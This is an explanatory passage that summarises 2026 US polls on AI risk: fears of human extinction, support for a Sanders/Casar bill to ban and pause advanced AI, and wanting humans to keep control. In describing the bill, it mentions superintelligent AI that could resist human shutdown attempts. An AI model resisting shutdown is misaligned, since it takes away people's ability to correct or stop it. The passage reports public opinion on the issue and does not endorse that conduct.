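The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that in a poll of 2,064 adults for Politico, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. People can be concerned about a threat they think is unlikely, so the two polls do not conflict.

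The poll closest to the kill switch question asked about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would ban superintelligent AI that could resist human attempts to shut it down, and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules. Data for Progress polled more than 1,300 likely voters, and 68 per cent supported the bill while 25 per cent opposed it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Among Republicans, 63 per cent supported it.

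That result does not measure support for a kill switch, because the bill combined a ban with a pause. Support for a pause also depends on how pollsters describe it. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent favoured pausing development and 31 per cent favoured continuing it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans would rather slow AI down than stop it, partly because they want the United States to stay ahead of China.

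About eight in ten Americans want humans to keep control of AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). People could give that answer just as readily whether they trust an off switch to work or fear it will fail.
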